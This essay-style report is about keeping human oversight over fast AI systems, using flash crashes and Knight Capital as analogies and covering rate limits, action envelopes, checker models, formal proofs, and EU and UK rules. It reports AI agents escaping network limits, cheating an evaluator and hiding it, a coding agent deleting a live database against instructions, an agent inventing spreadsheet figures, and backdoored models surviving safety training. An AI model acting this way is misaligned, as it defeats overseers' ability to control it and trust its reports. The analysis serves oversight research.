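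The faster a system is, the larger the proportional slowdown from oversight. Suppose an agent acts every two seconds, one action in a hundred needs approval, and the agent waits ten minutes for each approval. A hundred actions then take 800 seconds instead of 200, so oversight makes the agent four times slower. If the agent becomes ten times faster, a hundred actions take 620 seconds instead of 20, and oversight makes it 31 times slower. The company then has more to gain from dropping the approvals, and a competitor that dropped them would finish far sooner. The pressure to approve quickly grows too.

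Making a fast mind wait for approval helps only if the overseer can judge what they are approving. The mind could prepare a plan in which every step looks routine, and a person who reviews each request separately might approve them all. More time to review each request might not help if the danger comes from how the steps combine.

Limits on what a system can reach don't depend on anyone's reactions or judgement while it runs, but someone has to set them up correctly beforehand. In September, OpenAI's agent was supposed to have no internet access. It got out through a part of the filter that nobody had closed, and the automatic stop that should have ended the run also failed.

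## Fast trading as a test of human oversight

People who run financial exchanges have faced this problem for longer than AI companies have. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) describes a chip, sold from around 2012, that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds. The paper compares this with the time a chess grandmaster takes just to notice that her king is in checkmate, which is about 650 milliseconds, or nearly 900,000 times as long. A person who supervises such a machine is in much the same position as one who supervises a fast mind, although this ratio is not a value of k, because the chip hardly thinks at all.

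### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 9% below its opening level, then recovered most of the sudden drop within about 15 minutes, as Golub, Keane and Poon recount in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). Staff of the US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated and published a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account of what happened.

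At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its investments against a fall in share prices. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The regulators did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that news outlets widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program whose only target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

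High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold much for long, and soon they were selling the contracts to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, yet ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The investigators called this "hot potato" trading. It added no real demand, but it raised the trading volume, which the selling program used to set its pace. For every 10,000 contracts the fast traders passed around in a minute, the program's rule let it sell about 900 more in the next.

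By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In the last half-second the price fell by 12.75 points, more than 1%, and almost half of that fall took place in 5 milliseconds.

Then all trading in the E-mini stopped for five seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contract trades, had a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The exchange's computers paused the market whenever a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to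 rise. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return.

Many individual shares went on falling. Korsmo (2014) describes Procter & Gamble losing 36% in less than four minutes, Accenture dropping from $40 to one cent in seconds, and Apple shares rising from about $250 to trade at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

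A different safeguard may have made some of these falls worse. At about 2:46, the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but other exchanges did not. According to CME Group's account of the day, orders then went to exchanges that may have had fewer buyers, and both shares reached their lowest price within the next two minutes. CME Group had an interest in making its own pause look good, and one of its examples doesn't fit, because 3M's shares hit their low before New York slowed them. Nanex, a market data firm, rejected the idea that the slowdown caused the crash. Still, the E-mini trades on a single exchange, so one pause stopped everyone, while a seller of Procter & Gamble could use another exchange.

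Nanex also disputed the role of the big seller and blamed delays in price data. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* summarises the official conclusion that the fast traders did not cause the crash but may have made it worse. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account that traded the E-mini that week, found that the fast traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. The fast traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. A supervisor watching any one of these firms for unusual behaviour would probably have found none.

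### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using part of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but it left the code in place. Two years later its engineers moved the function the old code used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested the code.

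In July 2012 a technician copied new software to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still had old code on it. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on that old code, so when customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server began running the old code. It received 212 small orders and kept sending out pieces of them long after they were complete. In 45 minutes it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second.

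From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing an error message that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account, but they could not tell where it was coming from because the account combined trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

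Knight's staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code started running on those servers too. Switching everything off would have been much safer, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The faulty trades left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. A simple program could have compared the positions with the limit and stopped trading at that point. Knight had similar automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the firm.

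Knight's staff took 45 minutes to work out what was happening and what to do, a delay too long to blame on slow reflexes. The program traded so fast that each minute of delay cost the firm about $10 million.

### Crashes that last less than a second

Johnson and colleagues looked for price movements too quick for any human to respond to. They searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all within less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases, about a dozen per trading day. Two of these, a crash and a spike, each lasted 25 milliseconds.

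The movements that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, so each doubling in size made them rarer by the same factor. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter ones, the pattern began to break down at about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes. They concluded that people drop out at these timescales and only machines are left trading. In the published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), they argue that this produces a new kind of behaviour, not just a faster version of the old one.

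Their explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple, so many of them end up doing the same thing. In their model, a program that looks at the last m price changes has

number of distinct strategies = 2<sup>m + 1</sup>

If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so about 60 of 1,000 programs would share each one. When a strategy signals a sale, all the programs using it sell at once. If m is 12, there are 8,192 strategies and most programs act alone. Johnson called the crowds of programs that act together "cyber mobs" in a university press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013).

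Critics traced most of these events to a simpler cause, a type of order called an intermarket sweep. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four turbulent months and attributed about 68% to these orders. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange. A trader with a lot to sell could take those prices and then sell the rest on one exchange at worse and worse prices, even if buyers on other exchanges were still offering more. On 7 October 2008, for example, 58 trades cut Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds, and the price then returned to its earlier level.

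*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) studied 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single large order that a human could have placed moved the price by at least 0.5%. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, so the study could not show exactly what happened within each event.

The critics better explain how most of these crashes begin. Their explanation is less reassuring about human oversight, because a person who starts a crash by pressing a key still can't stop it half a second later. Often nobody needs to, because the price recovers quickly. In Braun and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after one more trade. But in about 30% of cases, the price had regained less than a fifth of its movement many trades later, so some people who traded at the wrong moment lost money.

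### Halts and price bands

Two weeks after the flash crash, the head of the SEC told a Senate committee that exchanges would limit how far a share's price could move before trading paused (Schapiro, 2010). Since 2013 they have done this with price bands. For most large companies, nobody may trade a share at more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Sellers can no longer get around a pause by using another exchange, as they could with Procter & Gamble. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes until the next day.

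Sub-second crashes still happen. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted 526 of them in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the later ones were in American Airlines shares on a single day of frenzied trading. They attribute the crashes to moments when few people are offering to buy or sell, regardless of who is trading. The count is a poor test of the price bands, which prevent a share from falling to one cent but allow a fast 0.8% movement because it is well within a 5% band.

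Halts can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. Because the two levels were so close, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it quickly, before the market closed. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening, in its first week.

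On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. An exchange-traded fund should cost about as much as the shares it owns. With many of those shares paused, traders could not easily work out what they were worth, and some funds' prices fell far below that value. The US market-wide halt has a better record. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

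### Checks, kill switches and delays

Trading halts take effect after prices have moved, but the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's systems must reject orders that look like errors or duplicates, or that would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit. The check is automatic for every order, so it works at any trading speed.

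This rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had reviewed its controls, but mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the order-splitting program went wrong. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The case is evidence that firms can believe they comply with such a rule when they don't. It is only weak evidence against the checks themselves, because Knight lacked them where they were needed.

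A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. A person or a program can trigger it. The lessons for other brokers in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* include controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. A firm that uses its kill switch late still has to sell whatever it bought by mistake.

Some exchanges try to make speed less valuable. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. The delay gives the exchange time to update certain prices before a fast trader can take advantage of old ones. It is too short to help people react, since human reactions take several hundred times as long. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of fast traders taking advantage of old prices in the E-mini, where prices tended to rise in the second after fast traders had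 bought.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change. They found that opportunities to profit from small price differences between two investments that track the S&P 500 lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, while the profit from each hardly changed. Traders were spending heavily on speed just to beat one another. Budish and his coauthors would have exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. A faster trader gains only from news that arrives at the very end of the interval:

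share of news that the faster trader can exploit = speed advantage / length of interval

In a continuous market, a trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than a rival wins every race. If the market instead held an auction every tenth of a second, that advantage would matter for only 0.1% of news, and otherwise the better price would win. Large stock exchanges already open and close the day with auctions but trade continuously in between, so there is little evidence about how such frequent auctions would work on a big market. A tenth of a second would still be too short for a human to step in.

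### How far the comparison goes

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) use trading halts as a model for controlling AI because exchanges choose the stopping point in advance, while everyone is calm. The record supports choosing it in advance. The pause that steadied the E-mini needed no human decision on the day, whereas Knight's staff had more than two hours to decide and still got it wrong.

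But exchanges can monitor prices, which are unusually easy to track. A computer can detect a 5% fall, whereas no single measurement reveals that an AI agent has started to misuse its access to a company's files. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, which may be impossible after an agent's mistakes. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from normal, although people who had sold at half price had to accept their losses.

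Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, make irreversible harm central to their analysis of AI agents in finance, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They worry about many firms relying on the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent that makes a serious error one day in a thousand. If the errors are independent, about one firm's agent makes an error on an average day, and the other firms can absorb the shock. If the errors all come from a fault in a shared model, nothing happens on most days, but when the fault occurs, all the firms fail together, however many there are.

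Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their theoretical model, monitoring and circuit breakers can't lower the chance of an irreversible disaster. Only measures taken beforehand can, such as limiting how many firms depend on one model. The proof assumes that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action in time, and doesn't establish how often that is true. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real markets.

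The biggest difference is that the programs in these cases were not trying to evade oversight. The fund's program sold openly at the rate its owner had chosen, and Knight's systems sent 97 messages about the fault. An AI trying to avoid a halt could learn which limits trigger one and stay just inside them.

Navinder Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London, used a fast program to deceive other traders. He placed large orders to sell E-minis that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would expect the price to fall. He did this on the day of the flash crash and on other days, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation. Experts disagree about whether he contributed much to the crash. The exchange could see the orders as he placed them, but US authorities did not charge him until April 2015, almost five years after the crash.

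## Ways to keep control of a faster system

A trading halt applies to every trader on an exchange at once, but when an AI company makes its own system wait, its competitors' systems keep working. Making the system wait is still the most direct answer to a speed gap. The other remedies let the system keep most of its speed, but people depend on limits, checks or motives that may have faults nobody notices.

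### Slowing the system down

A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a given time. It reduces the damage the system can do before anyone stops it. Since the number of actions before a stop is the rate multiplied by the response delay, an overseer can work backwards:

highest safe rate = largest acceptable number of actions / response delay

A company can cap how fast its agents act, so that they can't do more damage than it can repair before it stops them. Suppose it could repair the damage from 100 bad actions. If it takes 35 seconds to notice and stop a problem, as long as OpenAI allows for the halt alone, its agents may together take almost three actions a second. If it takes ten minutes, they may take one every six seconds. The cap has to cover all the agents together, because a thousand agents that each act once a minute still take about 17 actions a second.

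A rate limit on actions doesn't slow thinking, so it gives little protection against a single, well-planned harmful act. A company could also restrict the system's computing power, but it would then lose the speed it was paying for.

Requiring approval before consequential steps guards against a single harmful act if the person approving it is really judging it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a plan for dividing software security work between people and AI, Ghanem (2026) proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers refuse with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If a machine is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer approves 500 of its requests in a row, the chance that all 500 were sound is about 1 in 24,000.

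An AI developer can also wait to build its next model until someone has checked the last one. Suppose two companies each need 60 days to build a model and 30 days to check it. The company that waits for each check finishes about four models a year, and the one that never waits finishes six. If AI then cuts the building time to 10 days but checking still takes 30, the first company finishes nine a year and the second finishes 36. A company therefore loses more output by waiting when development is faster, just as it does when its agents are faster.

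The heads of the leading AI companies described this trap in September 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of its most capable systems. But he also thought that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down, and that stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely. Investors' money also makes it harder to slow down. Anthropic alone had made computing agreements worth up to an estimated $517 billion in eleven months, many with commitments years into the future.

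Rivals have sometimes agreed to check each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Those inspectors could count missiles, but a treaty to pause AI development would need some equally clear sign that a rival had paused.

### Deciding in advance what may run fast

Some decisions can't wait for a person. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a security company's report of an intruder who moved from one computer to others in a network within 27 seconds. A defence that needs someone to read an alert, think about it and cut off access will be too late.

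Ghanem proposes that people make the decision earlier. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which sets out the kinds of action a machine may take at full speed and the limits on them. Everything inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine takes those actions without prior approval, and people check a sample afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if there is no time to get it, the machine cannot take the action.

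Whether an action is reversible in time depends on how quickly people notice a mistake as well as how quickly they can undo it:

time to notice + time to undo < time until the harm becomes permanent

Blocking a suspicious internet address for an hour is easy to undo, because the block ends by itself even if nobody notices it was a mistake. An email can't be undone once the recipient has read it, and a deleted file can be restored only while a backup exists. In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database although its instructions prohibited changes. The data survived because the platform had kept a copy. The supplier then separated live data from test data and made it easier to restore data. Ghanem considers these changes a minimal envelope.

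Reversibility is the most important of five properties that Ghanem uses to decide how much freedom a machine should have. The others are how much harm a mistake would do, whether there is time for a person to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence what the machine sees. The results for some typical tasks look like this:

| Task | Most freedom allowed | Reason or condition |
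|---|---|---|
| Ranking security alerts | The machine works alone | Ranking changes nothing in the network |
| Blocking an internet address | The machine acts within preset limits | The block expires by itself |
| Changing the code that controls logins | A person approves each change | The reviewer judges the code before reading the machine's reasons |
| Interpreting odd readings from a control system | The machine advises and a person decides | An attacker may have shaped what the machine considers normal |
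| Changing what the system is for | People decide | The machine may only write a draft |

A program has to enforce these limits, since people can't check each action against them in time. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a gateway between AI systems and a company's files and services. It would decide within a tenth of a second whether to allow each request, alter it, refuse it or hold it for a person. An agent that acts every two seconds would lose only about 5% of its time waiting for these decisions. But nobody has tested the design, and many organisations would first have to find their agents. In a survey that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite, only 38% monitored their AI traffic from end to end, and 17% monitored what agents sent one another.

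An envelope can fail because its limits apply to each action separately. Blocking one address for an hour does little harm, but blocking ten thousand might cut off a hospital and harm patients in ways that can't be undone. The envelope therefore also needs limits on totals. People have to set these limits before they know what will happen, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to widen them. Ghanem would record who allowed each change that widens them.

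Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions, checking a sample inside an envelope will catch more errors than approving every action. But reviewers who sample a tenth of the actions can catch at most about a tenth of the errors, so sampling would do better only if approving every action caught even fewer. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, students with an unreliable automated aid still responded to 59% of the events it missed. A better argument for sampling is that the company should be able to undo the missed errors, as long as someone notices them in time.

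The scheme is meant for software security, where backups and automatic restoration are common. Ghanem accepts that machines acting on the physical world would need separate treatment, because much of what they do can't be undone.

### Reviewing plans and results

An agent that acts every two seconds takes 14,400 actions in an eight-hour day. Its overseer could read the plan in the morning and the result in the evening instead of reviewing each action. This solves the problem of volume, because the amount of reading depends on the number of tasks, not the number of steps in each.

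*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight of single outputs as they appear from oversight of a system's record over days or weeks. For example, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report, while a system designer checks many reports to see if the AI is getting worse and needs retraining. Reviewing the record can reveal faults that no single report shows, such as worse results for one group of patients, but it mainly prevents future harm. If an AI's share of bad results rose from 1% to 2%, reviewers would have to check about 800 results to have an 80% chance of detecting the change without frequent false alarms. By then the AI would have produced about 16 bad results in the checked sample, and perhaps many more outside it.

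Reviewing goals takes even less effort, but people often neglect it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and may keep working after the person who wrote the instruction has moved to another job. They would give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the access that purpose requires, and an expiry date. On that date, the agent would stop unless someone decided that its goal was still worth pursuing.

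Overseers lose a lot of information when they stop reading the reasons for individual steps. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an agent that couldn't read photographed bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible figures. Anyone who saw only the plan and the spreadsheet would have thought the work was complete. The record of the step where the agent failed to read the bills could have exposed the problem.

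Results can also fail to show harm. Suppose an agent has to cut a warehouse's costs and cancels the fire insurance. Costs fall, and the monthly reports look good. The problem shows only when there is a fire. An overseer who saw the agent's reason for that step would have objected at once.

Good results can come from bad reasoning. A lending agent might approve someone because it misread an income figure, and the borrower might repay the loan anyway. If the bank counts that loan as a success, it learns nothing about how the agent will handle the next applicant. When a loan goes wrong, a bank that knows only the outcome can't tell which part of the agent's reasoning to correct.

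A company can store an agent's written reasons for its actions and read them only when a result looks odd or a random check selects it. These reasons may not include everything that led to an action, so they help most when overseers can compare them with a separate record of what the agent did. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the monitoring system, not the agent, keep that record.

An overseer can safely leave more unread when the result is easy to check. In *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026), Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero says a company can let an agent go "pretty far" when there is a clear right answer to test against. Jolly finds it much harder to leave people out when a decision involves judgement.

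### Machines that check machines

A second AI can review everything the first one does, at the same speed and at any hour. This could solve both the delay and the volume problems. However, it increases the computing bill and makes oversight somewhat less independent, because the two systems may make the same mistakes.

Ghanem adapts a formula that engineers developed in the 1980s for software written by separate teams:

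chance that an error escapes = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the checker tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the first system tends to make them. It is zero if there is no such tendency.

Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard. The first system makes an error on 2% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. The checker misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones. Averaged over all tasks, the error rate is 6.8% and the miss rate is 17%, so if the two were unrelated, an error would escape on about 1.2% of tasks. In this example, an error escapes on 4.2% of tasks, more than three times as many, because most errors happen on hard tasks, where the checker is weakest.

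People have the same problem. In one experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. AI models may be more alike than people are, since they learn from much of the same text. Ghanem describes a 2026 repetition of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from about 387 to 131. Another group found that combining five AI-written programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. So a second or third model helps a lot, but less than you would expect if you assumed the models' errors were independent.

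A checking model from another company may not be independent of the first system, because both companies may have trained on the same public material. Ghanem recommends measuring independence. Testers plant errors unrelated to the first system, then compare the share of these that the checker misses with the share it misses of the first system's own errors. In the example, the checker would miss 17% of errors spread evenly over all the tasks, but 61% of those the first system makes. There is also evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so testers would have to repeat the measurement with every new model.

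A model that checks work can also be misled, since it has to interpret the work much as a human reviewer does. A human who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion can be misled in a similar way, and is no longer an independent check.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Some checks don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's Claude, ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A mathematician reading eight hours a day, at five seconds a line, would need about eight years to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

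The certification could be so fast because a computer checks whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the step, how quickly, or why, so a false step would fail even in a proof of any length by an untrusted author. People have to read only the statement of the theorem, to make sure it says what Riemann conjectured, and the list of assumptions behind it, both of which are far shorter than the proof.

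If all of an AI's work were like this, a speed gap would matter much less. The checker could run as fast as the author, and it wouldn't share the author's faults. Ghanem prefers such checks wherever they exist, and software has many. Some tools test whether a program misuses its memory, and others feed it random input to see whether it crashes. In the final of a US government contest in 2025, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 security flaws the organisers had planted, repaired most of them, and discovered 18 real flaws nobody had known about.

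Most conduct has no such check because nobody can state precisely what would make it correct. Suppose an agent negotiates a lease for a shop. People disagree about what counts as a fair rent, and a formal definition wouldn't settle the disagreement. The agent also relies on facts about the building that no program can confirm from the text of the lease. It may take years to learn whether the lease was a good decision, because the neighborhood may change. The lease could therefore ruin the tenant even if every step in the agent's written reasoning followed logically from the one before.

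A check can cover part of such a task. A company might prove that its ordering program never buys more than 1,000 crates of fruit a day, but the program could still buy 1,000 crates of the wrong fruit every day. In Ghanem's terms, the checker compares the work with a specification, and only the people the system is for can say whether the specification is what they want. Overseers then spend a larger share of their time writing the specification.

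### Shaping what the system wants

Overseers would have much less need to watch a system that didn't want to do anything they would object to. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that building such a system has to be the long-term aim. He thinks restricting what a system can do is useful only for a while, because people will eventually want to use its abilities, and a system far more capable than they are may overcome limits they thought were secure.

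He considers several ways to give a system suitable motives. Developers could write down rules or goals directly, though it is hard to state everything people care about. They could limit its ambitions to doing a narrow job with little effect on anything else. They could have it work out what people would want if they thought more carefully. Or they could start with a mind whose motives are already decent and increase its abilities. This would suit a simulated human brain, which would start with a person's motives, though nobody knows whether these would survive thousands of years of subjective time.

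Giving a fast system good motives is an attractive remedy because good motives work at any speed, while monitoring gets harder as the system speeds up. But good motives don't prevent honest mistakes. Knight Capital's trading program lost the firm a fortune through error, without any bad motive.

The greatest difficulty is to confirm that the developers have succeeded. A system with bad motives may behave well during tests, because good behaviour is the way to gain more freedom. How much a test reveals follows from a standard rule of probability:

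odds of good motives after a test = odds before × (chance a good system passes / chance a bad system passes)

Suppose the developers initially think a system is equally likely to have good or bad motives, and that a good system would pass every test. If a bad system would fail 1% of tests, passing 500 of them reduces the chance of bad motives from 50% to less than 1%. If a bad system would pass every test, the chance is still 50% after 500 tests or 5 million, so running more tests faster doesn't help. The developers need tests that a bad system would be likely to fail, or a way to examine its motives without relying on its behaviour.

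Training may not remove bad behaviour either. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert security flaws into code under a particular condition. The model still did so after further training meant to make it safe.

Evidence from OpenAI is less artificial. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. When OpenAI removed a message board the agents had been using, they built another within days of the tests restarting. This behaviour doesn't show what the agents wanted, if anything, but it gives little reason to think developers can already rely on an agent's good motives alone.

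The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar judgement in a letter to the prime minister (AI Security Institute, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Shaping motives may be the only remedy that gets no harder to apply as systems speed up, but people still need the others because they can't yet tell well enough whether it has worked.

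### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. *Article 14* of its AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The law names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other bodily feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

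None of this is in force yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the law lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law that delayed the rules to these dates was published on 24 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

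Article 14 requires oversight to suit a system's risks and degree of autonomy, but it doesn't specify how quickly a stop has to work or how long a reviewer must have for each decision. It applies while a system is in use, so it would have come too late for OpenAI's agents, which caused trouble during training and testing.

Britain has so far called for action rather than passed a law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asks for international agreement on four points. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for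 good. Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

The pace of development prompted the call. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the prime minister's evidence to a parliamentary committee, Burnham quotes the AI Security Institute's view that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding them up. The four points don't yet specify how quickly a person must be able to step in. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

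Rosenbacke and colleagues make time central to their definition of control. People have control only if they can detect a problem, challenge the decision and intervene while this can still change the outcome. They call the last condition "temporal capacity". By this test, a person with full legal authority to stop a system has no control over it if the warning reaches them after the damage is done.

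To make the condition measurable, they ask AI companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. They say a company builds up "review debt" if development moves on before reviewers have dealt with important findings. In the earlier example, the company builds a model every 10 days and its reviewers need 30 days for each, so it would have about 24 unreviewed models after a year. Each company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next major step.

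The OpenAI incident shows why the delay is worth measuring. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its importance until an audit in July. An instant stop button wouldn't have shortened that delay.

Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat the two figures as a measure of safety, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it is. Companies could also start counting the building time late or define the review narrowly. Publishing the figures is a small burden for a company, so it is more likely to happen than a pause. But publication alone doesn't stop anything, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave binding consequences to later contracts and laws.

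### Two charges against oversight

Critics of these rules say that human review is already a formality in many workplaces. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an essay by a contributor to a European Commission website, gives the example of a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. Over eight hours, that leaves about 29 seconds for each. The signature makes the radiologist legally responsible, although nobody has really examined the scans. Gaube and colleagues also warn that people can be made responsible for preventing harm without having the means to prevent it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

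Companies with very large volumes of work hardly dispute this. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, said at the conference Oreskovic covered that there would never be enough humans to put in every loop.

The essay goes too far when it treats one failure as proof that no human review can work. Its main evidence is that lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American firm, filed documents citing cases that an AI had invented. The example shows that skilled people can miss such errors, but not how often they catch them. A reviewer with an hour for a document is also in a very different position from one with 29 seconds.

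The essay also argues that automated oversight only moves the problem. If a company checks one unreliable model with another of the same kind, it may get a clean report even though no one has confirmed that the work is sound. The essay compares this to the credit ratings banks relied on before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms being rated paid for the ratings. It predicts that monitored systems will get better over time at whatever their monitors fail to notice.

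Ghanem's analysis supports the first part of this charge but not the conclusion that automated checks are useless. Different models catch some of each other's errors, and a mechanical check doesn't share their faults. Ghanem would have people decide what a system is for, answer for what it does, and be able to stop it. They could do all of this without approving individual actions, so the radiologist's 29 seconds are as much a reason to use people differently as a reason not to use them. Someone must still decide how far to trust the checks, and that person needs enough time and information to decide well.

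The essay's own solution is to make models reliable in the first place. A company that tried this would still need people, other models or mechanical checks to find out whether it had succeeded.
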